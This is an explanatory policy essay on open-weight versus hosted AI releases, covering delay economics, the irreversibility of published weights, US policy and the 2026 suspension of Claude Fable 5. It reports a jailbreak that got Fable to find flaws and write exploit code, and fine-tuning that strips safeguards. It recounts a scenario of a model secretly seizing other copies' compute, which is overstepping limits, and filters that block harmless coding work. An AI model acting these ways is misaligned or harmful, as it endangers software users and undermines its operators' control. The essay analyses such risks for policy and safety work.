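- Publishing now yields 36 units of benefit. Publishing after the hosted window yields 35 in total, because some users need the weights and have to wait.
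- The model is dangerous with a probability of 10%. If it is, publishing the weights causes 200 units of harm.
- The window itself causes 5 units of harm if the model is dangerous, since some people misuse it before anyone notices.
- If the developer detects the danger, it withdraws the model, which by then has produced 2 units of benefit.

Publishing now is worth 36 − 0.1 × 200 = 16 units.

If the developer waits, there are three possible outcomes. The model is safe with a probability of 90%, which yields 35 units. If it is dangerous and the developer detects this, the result is 2 − 5 = −3. If it is dangerous and the developer misses it, the weights go out anyway and the result is 35 − 5 − 200 = −170. With d as the chance of detecting a real danger, the value of waiting is

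0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × [d × (−3) + (1 − d) × (−170)] = 14.5 + 16.7d

With no chance of detecting a dangerous model, waiting is worth 14.5 units, which is 1.5 less than publishing now. One unit of the difference is delayed benefit, and the other half unit is the average harm during the window. The option value of waiting is 16.7d, where d is the share of dangerous models the developer would detect. It offsets the 1.5-unit loss once d reaches 1.5 / 16.7, or about 9%. If the developer would detect seven in ten dangerous models, waiting is worth 26.2 units.

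At d = 0.7, three months without a detection lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 3.2%. The developer then publishes the weights despite the remaining risk, which the figure of 26.2 units already takes into account.

Waiting remains better under fairly large changes to the other numbers. At the same detection rate, it is better as long as the chance of danger is above about 0.9%. It is also better unless waiting forfeits more than about 12 of the 36 units of benefit. The example assumes no false alarms, but waiting would still be better if the developer wrongly withdrew up to about a third of safe models after they had provided 2 units of benefit.

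Publishing now can be better than waiting if attackers could do most of the damage with other models, because the release is then responsible only for the harm it adds. Let s be the share of the 200 units of harm that would happen regardless. Publishing now is then worth 36 − 20 × (1 − s), and waiting with d = 0.7 is worth 32.2 − 6 × (1 − s). Publishing now is better once s is above about 73%, which means the release adds less than about 54 units of harm.

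That threshold assumes that the benefits, like the harms, exclude what people could get from substitutes. A rival model that gives attackers most of what they want probably does the same for ordinary users. If substitutes shrink every benefit and harm in the example by the same share, the advantage of waiting shrinks by that share but doesn't disappear. A developer that adjusts only the harms for substitutes will publish too readily.

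The same arithmetic shows why a developer acting in its own interest might publish too early. Suppose it would bear only a quarter of the 200 units of harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers would bear the rest. Publishing now is then worth 31 units to the developer and waiting is worth about 30.7, so it publishes, even though waiting is still about 10 units better for everyone combined.

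All these results depend on d, which the developer has to estimate before seeing the harm. Three months might be long enough to detect a wave of break-ins but would reveal little about a harm that takes five years to build up. For such a harm, d could be close to zero, and the developer would give up 1.5 units by waiting and gain almost nothing. The two weeks between the launch of GLM-5.3 and the publication of its weights gave Z.ai even less time to learn from use.

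### Delay is irreversible too

People who oppose waiting can also appeal to irreversibility. A death caused by a treatment arriving three months late is as permanent as one caused by an attack on a hospital, so a delay meant to keep one option open can permanently remove others.

A delay may also lose more benefit than the release would produce in its first months. In the calculation with yearly flows, the release produces only 0.1 units of benefit in its first three months. But postponing it by three months delays all the later benefits too, so five years after the original release date, people have had 2.0 units less benefit.

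Drug regulation has an old debate about the value of waiting. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration is too slow because the public punishes it more for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. Newspapers can find and name some of the victims of a bad drug, while the people who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". AI developers face a similar imbalance, because fast harms are easier to trace to a model than slow benefits.

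Economists have tried to count both kinds of death. In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for quicker reviews. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* summarises a study which estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The study also estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

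By those figures, speed saved at least two and a half times as much life as it took away. However, the analysis relies on a number of assumptions, according to the NBER summary. The harm estimate also drew on side-effect reports sent to the FDA. If those reports missed many deaths from Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, the ratio would be lower.

Tomas Philipson, who co-wrote the study, still argues for faster approval. A 2026 report he co-wrote estimates that approving drugs and medical devices one to six years sooner could be worth trillions of dollars, according to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*.

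In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the right amount of caution depends on the disease. Regulators usually design trials so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best limit was 27.9%, because patients lose so much by waiting. For some less deadly diseases, they found the usual standard too lenient.

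For AI, this means a developer should ask what users would do during the delay. Programmers lose little by waiting three months for a slightly better coding assistant if they already have good ones. Users could lose much more by waiting for a model that does something useful that no other tool can do.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a broader objection to the principle that people should avoid a risky step until someone has shown it to be safe. He argues that the strong form of this principle "leads in no direction at all", because inaction also carries risks. Banning a drug risks the lives of the patients it would have helped, so the principle forbids both the drug and the ban. It seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, and a vivid disaster can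 make them forget to consider how likely it is.

This objection defeats a rule that developers must never publish weights while any doubt remains. It has less force against the hosted window, because waiting is still the better choice in that example after counting the cost of delay. Sunstein himself defends a narrower kind of caution, arguing in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) that it often makes sense to pay a premium to keep options open when a loss might be irreversible. In the hosted-window example, that premium is 1.5 units.

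The drug comparison also overstates the loss from a hosted window. Most patients can't take a drug before its approval, but most people who want an AI model can use it while the developer holds back the weights. A firm can begin connecting the model to its records and retraining its staff on the first day, so most of the later benefits need not arrive three months late. The delay mainly affects people who aren't helped by hosted access, such as a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server, or a researcher who needs to study the weights.

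A dangerous drug mostly harms the patients who take it, who also stood to gain from it, while a dangerous model can harm people who never used it. A regulator can also limit the damage from approving an unsafe drug too early by ordering it off the market, but a developer that publishes a model's weights too early cannot recall them.

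## What cannot be undone after an open-weight release

Nobody can take back published weights, but the resulting harm depends on how long the model stays dangerous and what attackers could have used instead. Permanence also benefits users who want a model that nobody can take away.

### What the developer loses

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

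The developer of an open-weight model can't spot patterns of abuse or trace an attack back to a user, as Tse and colleagues point out, so it can't ban the people responsible. It also can't ensure that the model labels its output. A hosted image service can put a hidden mark in every picture, but people who run the weights themselves can leave it out, which makes fakes harder to identify.

Honest users can miss safety updates too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can ensure that every copy of an open-weight model receives them. If hundreds of companies build products on the same few models, their products inherit any flaws in those models. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A company may therefore unknowingly run a model that is less safe than the one the developer tested.

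### Why takedowns don't recover copies

In early 2023 Meta released the language model LLaMA and restricted who could have its weights, but users passed them on anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. It adds that users can keep sharing weights over the developer's objections through peer-to-peer networks. People on these networks download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so the developer has no central server to shut down.

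Some developers release model weights through systems designed to escape control by any one party. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through one such system, the peer-to-peer network BitTorrent, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. When a developer uses an ordinary website instead, deleting the official copy only stops new downloads from that page.

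A developer can attach stricter licence terms to future downloads, but if the original licence was permissive, such as MIT, people can generally keep using the copies they already have.

A website that blocks a released model's original files by name or digital fingerprint will miss versions that someone has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

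US senators have tried to cover modified versions of released models in a defence bill for 2027. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that the bill would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from listed Chinese companies, along with "derivative models". These include fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and models trained on a listed model's output. Such a rule could deter defence contractors, who risk losing government business if they break it, but it would not affect a criminal with a private copy.

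### The controls that remain

Governments and developers can still put pressure on companies that run open-weight models for other people. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between running a model on one's own machine, on general-purpose rented computers, and through a service that specialises in hosting models. A specialised host knows which models its customers use, so a developer could ask it to monitor use or block abuse. NTIA expects takedown requests to work better for large and heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Such requests can do almost nothing about a small model running on a laptop.

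Hosts in other countries may not cooperate, and criminals can run their own servers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects a black market in access to powerful open-weight models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

The United States also restricts computing power. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued a rule to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by using advanced American chips remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre needs a licence for its chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

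The rule could delay new Chinese models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new restrictions could push it into 2027. Part of that delay came from American companies' efforts to prevent distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers.

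These controls slow the development of new models but do little about models already released. A criminal group in Europe with its own chips and a copy of GLM-5.3 can run it without a US licence. Even Z.ai partly got around the shortage. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Export rules can be very effective against hosted models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could have disabled published weights in this way. Khawam argues that export controls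 can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

A government could instead require a licence before publication. Just Security objects that this would end open access, because developers would have to check each user's identity, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse. An American rule also wouldn't bind a developer in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration put some closed models' weights under export control but exempted published weights, and the next administration soon dropped the rule.

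### How long the danger lasts

The weights stay public forever, but the harm may not continue at the same rate. Suppose that a model causes harm at an initial rate of 10 units a year, and that this rate falls by half every L years as defences improve and attackers move on to other tools. The harm still to come at time t is

remaining harm = 10 × (L / ln 2) × 2^(−t/L)

The developer of an open-weight model can't prevent any of the later harms that a hosted provider would avoid by withdrawing the model after three months.

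| Time for the yearly harm to halve | Harm in the first three months | Harm after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 26.5 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 69.7 |

The harm in the first three months is almost the same in every row, so a developer would learn little from early monitoring about how much harm results from being unable to withdraw the model. The developer needs to know how quickly people can defend themselves. They can patch many software flaws within weeks, but a vaccine against a new pathogen would probably take much longer.

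A newer model can also make an old one obsolete for attackers. If a criminal can download something better, taking back GLM-5.3 would hardly help anyone. But if all the better models stay on monitored servers, GLM-5.3 remains the best model the criminal can run in private.

Hardware also limits who can use the largest models. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, runs on eight H200s, which are Nvidia AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model at its release, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At one byte per weight, just holding the model in memory would take at least 20 H200s.

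That barrier is already fairly low for an organised group. Compressing Kimi K3 to half a byte per weight would cut the minimum to ten chips, usually with some loss of quality. Renting chips is cheaper than buying them. The Business Times quotes $7.19 an hour for the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, so eight would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day. The cloud company renting them out might notice a crime, but if Saxe's black market appears, attackers won't need any hardware of their own.

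People can also make a published model more capable by fine-tuning it for a particular task or connecting it to software that lets it work on its own for longer. Tse and colleagues argue that a model's risk can change with its surroundings even if its abilities don't, for instance when someone builds it into a critical system. They therefore recommend that developers of open-weight models act on warning signs at lower levels of capability than developers of hosted models do.

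Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open-weight models, but that governments would ban such models long before the internet collapsed. This is a reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. A ban could prevent the release of some better models, but it would come too late to recover the copies that did the damage. The argument is weaker for a harm that could be enormous the first time it happens, such as an engineered pandemic, because governments would get no warning from smaller losses.

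### The marginal-harm argument

Kapoor and colleagues made the most influential argument against judging open-weight models by what they can do in isolation. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A release is responsible only for the harm it adds to what people could do without it.
2. People who want to cause harm already have closed models, web search and older tools, and their targets already have some defences.
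3. Showing that an open-weight model can help with an attack therefore doesn't show that its release makes attacks more common or more damaging.
4. Most past research on seven common kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, did not clearly make that comparison.
5. The research therefore couldn't establish how much harm open-weight models add.

This conclusion is that evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues found reasons to think that the added risk was low in some cases, such as using models to find software flaws automatically. But they called for more research and expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

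They also proposed a six-step method for measuring marginal harm, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Take a criminal who uses an open-weight model to write fraudulent e-mails to hospital staff. An analyst would:

1. Specify who the criminal is and what they want.
2. Estimate how much of this fraud would happen without open-weight models.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters and staff training.
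4. Look for evidence that the model makes more of the e-mails succeed.
5. Ask how hard it would be for hospitals to defend themselves against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

Measuring a model's marginal risk means comparing it with existing sources, which avoids blaming the model for information that anyone could find online. Stanford HAI, a university institute, calls an MIT study that left out this comparison a "cautionary tale". The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 states that high-level consensus had emerged on marginal risk as the measure to use.

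One objection to judging a release by the risk it adds to existing tools is that small risks can add up unnoticed, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose attackers succeed in 10% of attempts, each new open-weight model adds two percentage points, and developers publish any model that adds less than three. After five releases, attackers succeed 20% of the time, although every model passed the test. Comparing each model with the tools available before the first release would have stopped the second release, because the total increase would have reached four points.

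That reply doesn't show that a developer acting alone should hold back, though. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, one company's restraint prevents very little harm. Limiting the total harm requires a rule or agreement that covers several developers, including those in other countries.

Saxe replies instead that a hosted model is a poor substitute for a private copy. Attackers who used hosted models had to keep replacing banned accounts, and the provider's logs could later reveal their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this deterred many attackers. If so, an open-weight model can add considerable harm even when a hosted model is just as capable, because it lets attackers work unseen. An analyst can account for this in the second step of the method by asking what attackers would do with a monitored model, instead of what the model could do for them.

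The size of this effect is still uncertain. Saxe expected attackers to take up GLM-5.2 quickly after its release in June 2026, but Rapid7's count of newly exploited serious flaws barely rose between the second and third quarters. One quarter is a short time, though, and the count leaves out scams and other crimes that don't use a new flaw. An August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

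Saxe wants defenders to get the best models quickly, including hosted ones, even if some attackers then get them too. He doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

A developer that can't withdraw a model after release can try to make it less dangerous beforehand. One method is to filter the training data, removing documents about dangerous pathogens, for example, so that the model never learns what they contain. This is more promising than removing the knowledge after training, which researchers have found hard to do.

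Filtering training data has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues review studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats and made them harder to retrain for harmful uses with a small number of examples. But another study found a form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The effects seem to last longer when filtering removes a whole area of science or engineering than when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

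Filtering also removes useful knowledge. One method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but discarded many harmless documents. The problem is worse in computer security, because defending a network takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. A developer could probably remove much of the dangerous biology from a general-purpose model without most users noticing, but programmers would soon notice if a coding model knew nothing about security flaws.

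Researchers are also working on training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so these methods can only make removal take more work. That may stop a lone amateur, but a group that succeeds can share its modified model with everyone. The safeguards therefore have to deter the most capable group willing to publish its work, or at least delay it long enough for defences to improve.

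### The benefits of permanence

Hospitals, banks and law firms can run an open-weight model on their own machines, even without an internet connection, and don't have to send confidential data to anyone. A provider could offer some of this privacy without publishing the weights by installing a copy on a customer's premises under contract, but few small clinics or researchers could negotiate one.

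Research depends more directly on permanence. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model the first team used, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models regularly retire them. Researchers also need the weights to study how a model works internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. But to find out where a model's biases come from, researchers usually need the training data as well.

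Permanence prevents a developer from stopping early harms, but it also protects users from sudden withdrawal by the developer or a government. While Claude Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026, a company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines could have kept working. This protection matters most for slow benefits. A hospital that spends three years connecting a model to its records and training its staff gets little in return if the provider retires the model in the fourth year.

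Control over one's own tools is a large part of the technology industry's case for open-weight models. According to a letter published by Microsoft (2026), these models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The companies behind such letters have a commercial interest in open-weight models, but so do many of their customers. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026).

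Users who keep a model for years also have to maintain it. They may miss safety fixes, and Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models usually don't see the user feedback that helps developers of closed models make improvements.

### US policy since 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models, which NTIA published in July 2024. The study found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, track how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew.

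This plan to watch before acting has a problem, which NTIA partly recognised: a release can't be undone. NTIA warned that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had created or released models with the relevant capabilities. The government could then restrict later models, but it couldn't recover the one that had provided the evidence. Watching first is safest when an early model does limited harm and that harm reveals the risk of worse from later models.

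The Trump administration has gone further in reviewing closed models than open ones. After an executive order on 2 June 2026, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for checking the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. If so, the government would review models that a provider can still withdraw but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear.

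An article in Tech Policy Press opposes both a ban on open-weight models and an exemption for them. It argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tying the degree of openness to a model's assessed risk.

Chinese models have received most of the political attention. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions.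 OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic and Amazon had not signed when ComplexDiscovery reported on the letter.

By mid-October the United States had not banned commercial use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou. Members of Congress were instead trying to keep them out of government. Besides the defence bill, a House bill introduced that month would prohibit federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, but neither bill was law at the time.

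*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that an American ban on open-weight models would make the world less safe, because most of the capable ones are Chinese and would continue to spread elsewhere. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards. The Energy Department already promotes open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. Hedlin's plan could give users safer models to choose from, but an attacker could still pick the least safe one available.

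A law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a court challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that lawmakers build protections for speech into any licensing system regardless.

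## Recalling a hosted model in practice

A company that hosts its model can switch it off for everyone. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, less than five hours after receiving a US government order, and the model stayed off for almost 19 days.

Switching off a hosted model is only one step in recalling it. The provider first has to detect a problem, confirm that it is serious and decide what to do. After restricting the model or switching it off, it has to move users to a fallback, repair the fault and restore access.

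### The steps of a recall

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapt these steps from the way companies respond to computer break-ins. A provider can learn of a problem from its own filters, repeated tests of the deployed model, outside researchers, customers' complaints or the news. Its staff must then work out whether an alarm reflects a real incident, a harmless test or a mistake. If most alarms are false, staff start to ignore them, and any false alarm that shuts the model down automatically cuts off customers needlessly. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for switching the model off.

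The company also needs to decide in advance who may shut a model down. In one scenario in the proposal, a model secretly takes over requests that customers sent to other copies of it, to get more computing power for its own task. Customers begin marking answers as unsatisfactory, and when the share passes 3%, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that something is tampering with the requests, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader checks the response plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line stop the line.

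The provider's controls differ in how much they take away from ordinary users:

| Response | Example | What ordinary users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Keep access only for approved customers | The whole model, if they aren't on the list |
| Limit volume | Cap the number of requests per hour | Speed, for heavy users |
| Limit features | Shorten the text the model can take in at once, or stop it from setting its own sub-goals | Work on long documents, or long unsupervised tasks |
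| Limit uses | Ban the model from high-stakes applications | Products in those fields |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model until outside experts approve its return | Everything the model did for them |

The narrowest response isn't always enough. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around a hosted model's filters faster than the provider can block them. The provider considers keeping the hosted model available to approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

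Some customers, such as emergency services, need a replacement immediately. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the provider contact these safety-critical customers first and move them to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. This works only if the customer has set up the replacement beforehand, so they also recommend contracts that require customers to do so.

A provider can contain one person's misuse by closing their account, but this does nothing about a pathogen design the person has already sent to others. Repairing the problem means changing the model or its filters so that the next person can't get the same design. The provider then has to test whether the repair works and whether it broke anything else, ideally with help from outside experts. If no repair is good enough, the suspension should become permanent.

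### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending software. Most of the times given below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Axios article relied partly on unnamed officials and company sources.

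| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about a way around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
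| 26 June | The government lets a list of US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | General access to Fable returns |

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had phrased requests in a way that got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, a method known in the industry as a jailbreak. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency concluded that users could remove Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

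The order required a licence for foreign users, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

#### The government's reasons

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports the formal reason Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave in his letter to Anthropic. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a related worry that the Chinese government might gain access to Mythos and copy its abilities by distillation.

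Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own security.

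These reasons call for different remedies. A better filter could fix the jailbreak, but it would not give the government more time to secure its networks. A ban on foreign users makes little sense as a response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same method. The order protected against American misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans and foreigners apart.

#### Anthropic's objections

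Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing dangerous. In its statement on 12 June, it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government before the release and received its approval.

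Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. According to Forrester's *Total Recall*, Fable had refused to review some code for security issues but, after a multistep manual process, complied when asked to fix the code. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the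 restrictions.

On the evidence made public, Anthropic has the better case about Amazon's report. The government may still have been right to worry, because the NSA did not publish its review and a method that exposes harmless abilities might lead someone to a more dangerous method within days. The two sides also had no agreed scale for rating a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

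#### The repair and its costs

Anthropic fixed the fault by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The new classifier stops Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

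The new classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, to leave a margin for error. Even a fairly accurate filter stops mostly harmless requests when misuse is rare. Suppose one coding request in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a filter catches 99% of those attempts but also wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests. About ten of every eleven requests it stops would then be harmless. Anthropic hasn't published the real rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how much more useful work the new classifier blocks.

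The government restored access in stages. Its letter of 26 June cleared Mythos for the organisations on an attached list and for Anthropic's foreign employees, while Fable stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Until then, the order had barred some of Anthropic's staff from the models they were supposed to repair. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos, the less protected model, came back first because only vetted organisations could use it.

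The interruption probably did little harm to most companies. Forrester points out that few had built Fable into their products in the three days it was available. Companies that had adopted it fastest were affected more. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that tasks already running failed, while new requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable also disappeared from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

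The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised customers to find every internal tool, automated workflow and supplier that might use either model. Customers also had to consider whether their contracts, data rules or industry regulations required them to check the replacement before switching. A bank that has tested Fable for reviewing loan applications, for example, can't assume that Opus 4.8 will make the same decisions.

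The suspension also made foreign customers less willing to trust American models. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers at the time. If some of them now hesitate to build on hosted models, the recall will continue to delay slow benefits long after access returned, and that loss will be hard to measure.

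### A substitute arrives during the recall

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, while Fable was unavailable. Sources disagree about the date because the release had two stages. Willison (2026) explains in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai opened the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. NVIDIA (2026) also dates the weights on Hugging Face to 16 June. Subscribers could therefore use the hosted model the day after Fable went offline, three days before anyone could download the weights.

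The recall did not cause this release, since Z.ai must have finished training the model earlier, but the recall may have affected its timing. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls the Saturday launch unusual and suggests that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of the mood against Anthropic. By 17 June, Willison could rent GLM-5.2 from nine providers, most charging less than a third of Opus 4.8's input price.

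GLM-5.2 was a weaker substitute for Fable than Opus 4.8 was. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026) reports a test of how well models prepare business documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. The test uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks competitors by how often they beat each other. Fable scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. Under the usual Elo formula, GLM-5.2 would win about 14% of comparisons with Fable and 37% with Opus 4.8. A customer who only wanted the best available replacement would have stayed with Anthropic and used Opus 4.8.

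How much a recall protects people depends on how much worse the attackers' remaining options are. If Fable's jailbreak let attackers do only what they could already do with Kimi K2.7 or GLM-5.2, switching Fable off prevented almost no harm. If it gave them the full hacking ability of Mythos, those substitutes were much worse and the recall protected people, at least until someone published weights with similar abilities. The document test can't show which was the case, because it doesn't measure hacking.

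A recall can also become less protective over time. On 12 June the US government could remove Fable from the market with a letter, but four days later a fairly capable alternative was on the internet for anyone to download and keep. A provider that suspends a model for several weeks therefore needs to compare it with substitutes again, because a suspension that made sense in the first week might only inconvenience honest users by the third.

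### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

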